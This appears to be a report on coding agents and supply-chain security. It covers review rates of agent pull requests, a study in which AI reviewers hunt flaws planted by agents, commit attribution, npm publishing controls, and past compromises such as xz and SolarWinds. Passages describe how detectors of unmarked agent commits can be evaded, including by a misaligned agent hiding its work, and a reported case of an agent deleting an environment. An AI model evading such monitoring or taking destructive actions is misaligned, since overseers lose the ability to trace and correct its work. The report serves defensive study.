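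A low merge rate isn't good evidence of bad code either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, with 953 human ones in the same five repositories. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Among pull requests that someone other than the author had approved, the rates were 95% and 96%. Slightly more than half of the gap came from pull requests that nobody else had approved. In that group, 61% of the human pull requests were merged, usually by their own authors, but only 12% of the agents' were.

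Merge rates also depend on the mix of projects. In infrastructure code up to May 2026, Barrak and colleagues found that 87.4% of agents' work submitted under developers' own accounts was merged, compared with 78.9% of human work. Within the same repositories, however, the agents' work was merged slightly less often than human work.

How much agent code goes in without review depends on what counts as a review. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes an enlarged dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests up to August 2025, including 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no review on 61.4% of those 33,596, and a human reviewer on only 15.9%. But in repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people reviewed the two at similar rates, about 30% of the ag

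ent ones and 31% of the human ones.

Duma and colleagues seem to have counted discussion comments but not silent approvals, so the true shares are probably higher. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used the same dataset, limited to closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, and classed only 1,249 of 11,048 as having no human comments. But not every human comment is a review. In the repositories Duma and colleagues compared, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent.

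More recent data suggest that human review of agents' pull requests has become much more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests up to February 2026 from 2,860 repositories that had at least ten stars and contained both agent and human work. In mid-2025, these projects merged over half of agents' pull requests without human review. By February 2026, they merged about 12% this way, close to the 14% rate for human pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, compared with about eight hours for a human's.

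The reviewer is often the person who gave the agent the task. Averaged across projects, that person was the only human involved in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, whereas human authors were the only participants in 21.5% of theirs. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that the same person did the reviewing and the committing in 78.9% of agent pull requests. The reviewer didn't write the code and may spot errors in it, but may also share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

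Agarwal and colleagues also found that, among projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' test changes went in without review, compared with 25% of bug fixes. A weakened test can let a later flaw through, even though test changes may look low-risk.

People may also review agents' work less carefully as they do more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's observation period to 36.8% in the second, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. Approval of human work in the same projects fell over the same months. Reviewers would have been right to approve more agent work if agents had improved during that time. The study didn't measure code quality, so it couldn't rule this out.

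### Changes per reviewer

A reviewer's daily load is the number of pull requests opened that day divided by the number of reviewers. Suppose the hotel-booking company has ten developers, who each open two pull requests a day and review two by colleagues. At 30 minutes per review, each developer spends an hour a day reviewing. If agents raise each developer's output to eight pull requests a day, reviewing takes four hours. If they still spend only an hour, each pull request gets seven and a half minutes.

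Some projects produce more changes than one person could read. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote a computer-checkable proof in 1,904 pull requests opened over 120 days, or about 16 a day. Spending half an hour on each would have taken one person eight hours a day, including weekends. AI reviewers started all 6,426 discussions of specific lines, and people mostly gave general direction. That project had a proof checker to reject invalid steps, which a booking site doesn't have.

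GitHub reported that agents opened more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026 (cited in Treude and Baltes, *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, 2026). AI World found that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests across 1 million open-source repositories in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025 (*AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code*, 2026).

Treude and Baltes also cite the analytics vendor Faros AI, which compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers. With high use, pull requests spent more than five times as long in review, and the number merged without review was 31.3% higher. This seems to conflict with the trend Agarwal and colleagues found, but Faros counted all pull requests, not only those from agents. Faros may also have missed some reviews, because some developers now review code in their conversation with the agent, which leaves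 no trace in the pull request. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports fewer human comments per line of code in open-source AI research projects, which also suggests that people are paying less attention.

The volume of agents' code would matter less if the code needed less checking, but the evidence on this conflicts. Nolan cites CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored pull requests as in human ones. Kraishan found that agents' code was less likely to contain a security weakness (odds ratio 0.63).

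Some projects reduce the review load by turning contributors away. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for, and OpenAI's Codex repository accepts no outside code. This doesn't help a company whose own developers run the agents.

### How well AI reviewers find planted flaws

AI tools already do much of the code review. By March 2026, Copilot performed more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to Mobrief's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026). *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

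In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find deliberate sabotage. They had AI agents plant exploitable flaws in real maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries, then gave the code to three reviewers to check and repair. Afterwards they ran each exploit on the repaired code, so a reviewer got credit only if it had removed the flaw. Of 1,088 working attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped 85%, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped 88% and GPT-6-Sol stopped 91%. The table shows how many attacks still worked after review.

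| Where the attacker hid the flaw | Attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol | Got past all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one change, knowing only the task | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
| In one change, with the project's real fix to copy from | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| In a long series of real changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |

AI reviewers, too, can miss more attacks when they have more changes to review. On the same 143 attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 90% when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them, but 80% when it saw the whole series. The projects' own tests didn't help catch the attacks.

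Yang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so their results don't show whether people would do better. In Anthropic's experiment, people missed most of the dangerous commands, but approving a command is a different and quicker task than reading a code change. People can also miss a hidden flaw, as they did with the xz backdoor, which an engineer later found by chance.

*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed well-known types of vulnerability and mostly commented on minor matters such as style and typos. AI reviewers have probably improved quickly since then.

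### Whether AI review can replace human review

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review, faster than people and at a scale people can't match. It says people should concentrate on long-lasting design decisions, security-critical code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The argument is strongest where the alternative is no review at all. The hotel company could have a model read all eighty of its daily changes and pay for two or three separate reviews of each.

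Extra reviews add less protection if the reviewers make the same mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security problems in their own code, which contained proven vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 of 89 vulnerable samples. A model can therefore catch many of its own errors when asked, but a project shouldn't count this as an independent check.

The CyberDual results also show that reviewers tend to miss the same attacks. All three reviewers missed 28 of the 1,088 attacks. If their misses had been unrelated, all three would have missed only about two, or about four after allowing for the three types of attack. Some flaws may be hard for any reviewer to see. Using different vendors helped, since a reviewer from a second vendor caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed.

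In most of its misses, GPT-6-Sol rejected the change but then repaired the wrong code. A project that discarded every rejected change would have stopped those attacks, but this would be practical only if the model rarely rejected harmless work.

Developers also act on AI comments less often than on human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. If most AI comments aren't worth acting on, developers may learn to ignore the important ones too. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The difference in merge rates is weaker evidence against AI review, because maintainers may choose to review changes they already expect to merge.

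### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

In March 2026, outages at Amazon's online shop led to a dispute about how much scrutiny AI-assisted changes had received. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the shop had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that left shoppers unable to check out or see prices.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of technology for Amazon's shop, examined the outages at a weekly meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents", listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, reports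 that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting.

Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the error had a wider impact than Amazon's systems should have allowed. The deletion could have been meant to correct a mistake or to avoid embarrassment. Neither version of the note establishes what caused the outages.

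Reports also disagree about whether Amazon added approval requirements. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. But Roytburg quotes Treadwell's plan for "controlled friction" in changes to the most important parts of the shop. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* calls this a temporary programme, and Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, which repeats a Business Insider report, puts the number of systems at roughly 335. The accounts would be compatible if the stricter rules covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

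If Amazon's account is right, a person acted on the AI tool's advice, so the tool didn't need access to production. Another reviewer might have caught the error, but only by knowing the wiki was out of date or checking the advice independently. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is one person's impression of a very large company.

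### Signatures and build provenance

After a merge, the remaining checks mostly verify where the release came from. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the release file and signs it with a private key. Users can then use the matching public key to check that the file has not changed since it was signed.

Build provenance is a signed record of which repository, commit and pipeline produced a released file. The SLSA standard sets requirements for these records. A user's software can check the record and reject a package that someone built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen key. npm itself doesn't require provenance, as the unauthorised Cline release showed.

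Suppose an agent adds a harmful line to the date library and the maintainer merges it. The pipeline builds exactly what is in the repository, so the signature is valid and the provenance is accurate. They show where the release came from, but not whether its code is harmless. After an attack, investigators can still use the provenance to trace the problem to the commit that introduced it.

*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) treats signatures and provenance as evidence an organisation can use to decide whether to admit outside software. The decision should also depend on what the software will be able to do. A component that will run with production credentials needs stronger checks than one that will run only in a test, even if both have perfect provenance.

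### Publishing rules at the registry

Registries can also control how a release is published. With trusted publishing on npm, a maintainer specifies which repository and workflow may publish a package. npm checks GitHub's signed statement about the job, as cloud providers do, so the project doesn't need to store a publishing key. As in the Codex case, anyone who can change what the approved workflow runs can still publish through it.

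An npm package can have up to ten trusted publishing configurations, according to npm's documentation. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a job has to match only one of them, so a job that fails a strict configuration can still publish under a looser one.

In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, in which the pipeline uploads a release to a queue, where it waits for a maintainer's approval (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). The approval requires two-factor authentication, but the upload doesn't (InfoQ, 2026). Trusted publishing configurations created since 3 September allow only staging unless the maintainer also permits direct publishing. Those created before 20 May can still publish directly, so many older projects won't have this protection until someone turns it on.

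With staging, an agent could write the date fix, merge it and start the release job, but the new version wouldn't reach users until the maintainer decided it was safe and approved it. In nuqs' *Staged publishing for supply-chain security*, the maintainer of a JavaScript library describes needing to confirm that a staged package is legitimate before releasing it. Comparing the package with the repository could reveal a tampered build, but not a harmful line that is in both. To find that, the maintainer would have to read every change since the last release, and agents may have made hundreds.

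## Agents acting under human accounts

When a release causes harm, investigators usually want to know who made the change. An agent on a developer's laptop often uses the developer's logins and keys, so GitHub and the cloud provider record its actions as the developer's.

### One change in six records

Suppose a developer at the hotel-booking company asks an agent on their laptop to speed up the site's search page. The agent does so, but in the same commit it changes the setting for how long the site keeps old bookings from ten years to ten days. A colleague approves the pull request without noticing this change, the developer merges it, and the new version deletes thousands of bookings overnight. An investigator checks six records.

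| Record | Where it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Commit author | Git's settings on the laptop | The developer |
| Committer (who recorded this version of the commit) | The same settings | The developer |
| Account that pushed | The key or token that GitHub accepted | The developer |
| Signature | A signing key on the laptop | The developer's key, marked "Verified" |
| User who triggered the pipeline | The account that merged the pull request | The developer |
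| Cloud session | The role that the pipeline job used | The deployment role, but no person |

All six would look the same if the developer had typed the change by hand. The investigator can't tell from them who changed the setting, whether the developer saw the change before the push, or whether a prompt injection steered the agent. The developer may not know either if they were doing something else at the time. A developer who deleted the bookings on purpose could also blame the agent.

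The author and committer fields are the weakest evidence of who made a commit, because Git copies them from settings that anyone can edit. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) shows how to set both to "Claude Code". In *Copilot commit signing* (2025), a person made a commit that appeared to come from Copilot, and only the missing "Verified" badge showed that it didn't. A signature is much harder to forge, but an agent that can use the developer's signing key produces a genuine one.

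GitHub's audit log can help a little, because its entries can include the ID of the token used, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*. If the developer gave the agent its own token, the investigator can separate the agent's actions from the developer's, even though both appear under one account. But the company has to look quickly. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of the documentation of four coding agents and of GitHub's own controls, notes that GitHub keeps audit entries for Git operations, such as pushes, for only seven days, and entries for reviews and approvals for 180 days.

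### Four ways to name the agent

| Method | What it names | How an action can go unmarked | Who can forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author line in the commit message | Whatever the text says | A setting turns the line off, or someone deletes it | Anyone who can write a commit |
| Separate bot account | The agent | The agent uses the developer's login instead | Anyone with the bot's credential |
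| Installed app | The app, which many people may share | The agent uses the developer's login instead | Anyone with the app's credential |
| Delegated credential | The agent and the person it works for | The agent uses the developer's login instead | Anyone who steals it before it expires, or who controls the service that issues it |

A separate identity therefore gives a reliable record only if the agent can't also reach the developer's own login.

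Agents on laptops mostly rely on the co-author line to show their involvement. They usually commit by running the same Git program as the developer, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that they may or may not identify themselves. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming the model, but users can replace or remove it. Cursor lets users and administrators turn its line off. Microsoft changed its default for crediting Copilot in VS Code in three consecutive releases, according to *Agent or Human?*. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the line in Codex's command-line program is also a setting that users can leave empty.

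Some developers have a reason to remove the disclosure line. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that most developers in its data acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few credited the tools with writing code, partly because developers feared how others would react. Commits that gave explicit credit received only slightly more scrutiny. A project can make its pipeline reject commits without this line, but the pipeline can't check whether the disclosure is true.

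Cloud agents usually leave better records. Each commit by Copilot's cloud agent names both Copilot and the person who started the task, and since March 2026 it has also linked to a log of the session (GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). The agent began signing its commits two weeks later (GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), which makes the kind of forgery described above easier to spot. Cognition's cloud agent, Devin, commits as a bot.

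The signature on commits by Cursor's cloud agents identifies the product, but in the documentation that Farrag and Saber read, Cursor doesn't say whether the agent or the person appears as the author. These agents can also request a token that proves to other services which agent run is contacting them. The token expires after five minutes and identifies the run, but not the program that made the request.

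### How well detectors find unmarked commits

If an agent leaves no mark, researchers have to identify it from the commit itself. *Agent or Human?* trained detectors on commits from 1,226 repositories after removing the agents' marks, then tested them on repositories they hadn't seen. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, which means it would rank a random agent commit as more likely to be an agent's than a random human commit about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

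Most of the detector's flags would be wrong, because agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits in the test. Among 10,000 such commits, 590 would be from agents. The detector would flag about 880 commits, of which about 290 would be from agents and nearly 600 from humans. It would miss the other 300 agent commits. Some of the apparent false positives may be unmarked agent work.

Most of the signal for detecting agents' commits came from how agents describe their work. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people. When the researchers compared commits of similar size and message length, one detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to chance. An agent that wrote short messages would therefore probably be hard to find, whether it did so because its user preferred them or because it was misaligned and trying to avoid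 notice.

Detectors also do badly with agents they haven't seen. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data and set the alarm threshold using other agents, the detector caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Performance on Copilot fell and later recovered without any change to the detector, apparently because for a while fewer of Copilot's messages used its standard template.

Studies of whole pull requests report better results. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) separated AI from human pull requests with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. But the test used a balanced sample, which produces far fewer false alarms than a realistic mix would. Here too, nearly all the signal came from the wording. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) scored 97.2% at telling five agents apart, an easier problem because every pull request came from one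 of the five.

### How much agent work leaves no mark

Researchers can rarely measure how many agent commits appear under human accounts, because they would need to know who wrote the unmarked ones. The mathematical proof project from the previous section is an exception, because agents made all 2,778 commits. According to *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, only 28.4% had a mark identifying an agent. The other 1,990 appeared under human accounts because agents running locally had inherited the Git logins on those machines. The share could be very different elsewhere, but these researchers had no evident reason to hide their agents, so default settings can put a large share of agent commits under human accounts.

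Studies that look for missed signs of AI authorship find lower rates. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found such signs in 5.5% of a sample of pull requests that the AIDev dataset labels as human. This is a minimum, because the check can't detect an agent that left no trace.

Even when commits are marked, the number found depends on the search method. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods. Searching only for the agent's own account, as many studies do, found 3.3% of them. Squash merging, which many projects use, can also erase marks by combining all of a pull request's commits into one. Khosravani and Mockus give this as the reason they found only 843 Codex commits, although AIDev lists more than 814,000 Codex pull requests.

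When a commit has no mark showing whether an agent wrote it, a dispute about its authorship may be impossible to settle. *Agent or Human?* describes a media player project whose maintainer closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines, judging it to be probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the commits showed who was right.

### Revoking access and counting people

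Suppose the hotel company decides its agent is unsafe. If the agent has its own app or bot account, an administrator can suspend it while the developers keep working. If the agent uses the developers' logins, the company has to replace them, which also interrupts the developers and any scripts that use the same logins. Finding the agent's changes is harder too, because a search for its name would miss every commit it made under a developer's login.

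However, giving an agent its own account can weaken code review. Many projects require two people to agree to a change, but GitHub counts accounts rather than people. If an agent opens a pull request under the developer's account, GitHub won't let the developer approve it, so a colleague has to. If the company gives the agent a bot account, the developer can ask the bot for a change and then approve it, with no second person involved. Requiring approval from someone other than the last pusher doesn't prevent this, because the bot pushed the change.

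GitHub avoids this with Copilot's cloud agent by recording who requested each task and not counting that person's approval. A company that creates its own bot would need a similar way to link the bot's work to the person who requested it.

An agent may also approve changes. Farrag and Saber describe a Cursor product that approves pull requests if it judges their risk to be below a limit set by the customer. Cursor runs such an automation under the login of the person who configured it until a team takes it over. The documented fields for a submitted review in GitHub's audit log don't show what the reviewer checked, or whether they approved the change or only commented.

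### Responsibility after an incident

Vendors' terms often make the user responsible for checking an agent's output, as Cursor's terms do for its suggestions. Farrag and Saber found no mechanism in the documentation they read for recording whether a user had done this. They may have missed one, since later readers refuted five of the study's eight other claims that something was undocumented.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) argues that the person directing the work is its author, however much of the code an agent wrote. This makes it clear who has to answer for a change. But the company also needs to know what went wrong to correct the agent's permissions or instructions, or the developer's habits, and it can't learn that from authorship alone.

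In the dispute over Amazon's Kiro, the agent reportedly had its operator's permissions, so a log with only the engineer's name would fit both Amazon's claim of user error and the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

### Standards for agent identity

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on this problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems with companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments on topics including auditing and non-repudiation, which means having enough proof of who did something that they can't credibly deny it.

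NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on those comments, warns that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user, which undermines non-repudiation. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it.

With a delegated credential, the hotel company's developer could log in to the company's identity service and start an agent. The service would issue the agent a short-lived token that names the developer and the agent and lists what the agent may do. When the agent sends a request, the receiving system would check the token and record both names. If the agent passes part of the task to another agent, the new token can name the developer and both agents, and allow less than the first token.

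Much of the technology already exists. NIST points to the login system OAuth and to SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs their own identities. A newer proposal, Transaction Tokens, would pass details of the original authorisation from one system to the next. NIST expects consumer products to be harder, because a company can't easily tell whether a customer or the customer's agent has logged in.

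NIST also cautions against relying on frequent approvals to show that a person was responsible, because the log may record consent to something the person never considered.

The project is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned NCCoE demonstration. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is less definite, saying the comments will help decide whether a demonstration is the best approach. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) Even a finished standard wouldn't show whether a stranger's text had steered an agent.

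### Whether vendors' session logs are enough

Agent vendors already log what their agents do, so someone might object that investigators don't need new identities. These logs can contain the evidence missing from the six records above. According to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*, a Copilot session log shows the model's reasoning and the tools it used. For Copilot's activity on GitHub, the audit log also identifies the agent, its session and the person who started it (GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*).

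The actions of agents on laptops are harder to log. GitHub says its audit log leaves out the prompts people send to Copilot locally, and that some companies have built their own tools to collect this data. In July 2026 it introduced a feature that sends prompts, responses and tool calls from several code editors to a customer's own logging system (GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). If the hotel company's developer had used Copilot with this feature turned on, the investigator could probably have found when the agent changed the setting. But companies have to turn the feature on themselves, only some types of enterprise account can use it, and GitHub shortens records larger than one megabyte.

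The investigator also has to know which log to search. If the commit has no session link, the developer might have used Copilot, Claude Code, both or neither. Finding the change in a Copilot log would be strong evidence that Copilot wrote it, but a failed search would prove little, because another vendor's agent could have made the change or the logging could have been off.

Full logs are long, but *Bridging the Gap* found that AI-written summaries left out or obscured important parts of the agent's decision-making. It suggests keeping complete logs of recent work and compressing older ones. If logs are saved only on the laptop, an agent with the developer's permissions may be able to edit or delete them. The company would need to copy them, as the agent works, to a system where the agent's credentials can't change them.

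## How far past supply-chain compromises spread

Reports of a supply-chain compromise usually lead with the largest number available, often a count of downloads or customers. Far fewer organisations may have run the harmful code, and the attackers may have used their access in only a few of them.

### A model of reach

The number of users an attacker ends up exploiting is the product of four quantities:

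exploited users = users who could receive the release × share who installed it × share where it ran × share the attacker went on to exploit

Suppose 20,000 companies use the date library, someone publishes a harmful version, and 15% of the companies, or 3,000, install it before the registry removes it. The code works only on Linux build machines, so it runs at 40% of those 3,000, or 1,200. The attacker has time to break further into 2% of the 1,200, which is 24 companies, though journalists would probably put 20,000 in the headline.

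The harm from a supply-chain compromise is the product of several quantities, so no one is harmed if any of them is zero. Amazon Q's altered extension reached users, for example, but a syntax error kept the harmful code from running.

Figures from real attacks rarely fit the model exactly, because one pipeline can download a package hundreds of times and one company can own thousands of machines. Many attacks also copy passwords automatically wherever they run. Here "exploited" means the attacker went on to use the access, so a company whose password was copied but never used counts only as having run the code.

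### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers were inside the company's systems by September 2019 and spent that autumn testing whether they could alter Orion's builds unnoticed. SecurityWeek reports that they sent out malicious updates between March and June 2020. The updates had SolarWinds' genuine signature. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

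The hidden code waited up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers and sent them the identity of the network it was on so they could choose which victims to pursue. The security company FireEye, one of those victims, discovered the campaign in December 2020 after noticing an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and said fewer than 18,000 might have used the altered version, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. A joint statement published by CISA (2021) gave a similar figure of approximately 18,000 affected customers and said "a much smaller number" had seen further activity on their systems. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks*. Together they make up about 0.6% of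 the 18,000.

SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers. It complained that news reports had used 18,000, a count of downloads, as the number of victims. Some customers who downloaded the software never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the code couldn't contact the attackers. The code could therefore run and contact the attackers at fewer than 18,000 customers, and the attackers exploited somewhat more than 0.6% of those.

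### Codecov and 3CX

Codecov measures how much of a program its tests cover. Its customers' pipelines downloaded a script from the company and ran it where it could read their secrets. Codecov had made a mistake in building a container image, leaving in it a key that allowed changes to the script. From 31 January 2021, an attacker used the key to add a line that sent the pipelines' secrets to an outside server. On 1 April, 60 days later, a customer noticed that the script's fingerprint didn't match the one Codecov had published.

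Codecov had about 29,000 customers at the time, though not all of them used the script. Reuters reported, citing investigators, that the attacker had used the stolen credentials to enter hundreds of customers' networks. If so, the attacker entered the networks of perhaps 1 to 3% of Codecov's customers. HashiCorp, the maker of Terraform, had to replace the key it used to sign its releases.

The attack on 3CX began with a compromise of another company's software. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed a trading program on a personal computer from the vendor's official website, where North Korean attackers had replaced it with an altered copy. The attackers stole the employee's work login, moved through 3CX's network and reached the machines that built its desktop phone app. The security company Mandiant said this was the first time it had seen one supply-chain attack lead to another.

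In March 2023, customers began reporting that their antivirus software was flagging the 3CX app. 3CX initially suspected a false alarm, but the security company CrowdStrike confirmed an attack on 29 March, a week after the first widely noted reports. 3CX claimed to have 600,000 client companies, but nobody has published a reliable count of those that ran the altered app. On most machines, the code collected basic information, such as browser history. Kaspersky found a more capable backdoor on fewer than ten machines and thought the attackers were mainly interested in cryptocurrency companies.

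### The xz backdoor, 2021–2024

The attacker who targeted xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in nearly every Linux system, began by contributing to the project rather than breaking into it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained xz for years. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, useful patch and then kept contributing.

During 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand it over to someone with more time. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that his mental health had limited what he could do. The accounts had almost no other history online, so many researchers believe they belonged to the same operation. Collin gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, though the patience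 and skill involved led many researchers to suspect a government.

Jia Tan also weakened an outside check, a free Google service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them unusual input. In July 2023, Jia Tan persuaded Google to turn off a feature in the service's tests of xz. Jia Tan gave a technical reason, but the backdoor later depended on that feature.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the decompressor. Version 5.6.0 of xz came out the next day. The script that activated the code was only in the release archive, so reading all the source code in the public repository would not have revealed it. On Debian and Fedora systems, the program that accepts remote logins loaded xz's library indirectly. The backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands through that program without logging in.

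Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small differences in speed on a development version of Debian. He noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time, and that a login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He remembered odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced the slow logins and the warnings to xz and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release.

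By then the altered versions had reached the testing and development branches of Debian, pre-release versions of Fedora, the security-testing system Kali, and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated system for ordinary users. They had not reached a stable release of Debian, Fedora or Ubuntu. But Jia Tan had been urging a Fedora maintainer to include the new version, and on 28 March asked Ubuntu to adopt it. Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04 both came out within the next four weeks, on 23 and 25 April. Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, had delayed its test release by a week to rebuild its packages.

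No one has confirmed that the attacker used the backdoor. If it had entered those stable releases, it could have reached a large share of the world's Linux servers, and the holder of the key alone would have decided how many to exploit.

### tj-actions, March 2025

Over 23,000 repositories used tj-actions, a pipeline component that identified changed files. Its compromise began in December 2024, when an attacker stole a token from the code-checking project SpotBugs through a workflow that ran strangers' code with access to secrets. The attacker used the token to reach a maintainer of another project, reviewdog, whose component tj-actions used in its own pipeline. Through reviewdog, the attacker then obtained a token that could be used to change tj-actions.

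On 14 March 2025 the attacker moved the version labels of the tj-actions component to code that copied each job's secrets into its log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. StepSecurity detected an unexpected network connection within hours, and GitHub took the component down the next day. Palo Alto Networks found that the attacker had first targeted a project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and went after all tj-actions users when that failed.

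This is the best-measured compromise. Endor Labs found 5,416 public repositories that referred to the component. Over 24 hours, 614 of them (11%) ran it, and 218 of those (36%) printed secrets in their logs. The attack exposed secrets in 4% of the repositories that referred to the component. Many of the secrets were automatic GitHub tokens that expired when the job ended, so the share that an attacker could have exploited was smaller.

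### The npm attacks of late 2025

On 8 September 2025, attackers took over the account of a maintainer who had published some of npm's most used packages. SEK's *Largest npm supply chain attack in history* describes a phishing email that threatened to block the account unless its owner updated the two-factor login. The attack affected 18 packages, which together were downloaded over 2.6 billion times a week.

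The code did unusually little harm for an attack delivered so widely. It redirected cryptocurrency payments made in a web browser, so it did nothing on most of the servers and build machines that installed it. The packages were available for about two hours, and researchers who traced the attackers' wallets found at most about a thousand dollars.

Shai-Hulud, the first successful npm worm of this kind, appeared a week later. It spread by itself, searching each machine for an npm token and using it to add its own code to other packages the victim could publish. An engineer raised the alarm on 15 September after noticing a strange package version, but the worm spread to more than 500 packages.

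The worm's second version, in November, ran before a package had finished installing. BeyondMachines reports that it started on 21 November, was detected on 24 November and used over 350 maintainers' accounts. Counts of affected packages range from 492 to 1,000. PostHog, one of the companies hit, traced its compromise to a workflow that had exposed a bot's token to an outsider's pull request six days before the harmful release. GitGuardian's data show that the worm ran on at least 6,943 machines, but nobody knows at how many organisations the stolen secrets were later used.

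### The largest case of 2026

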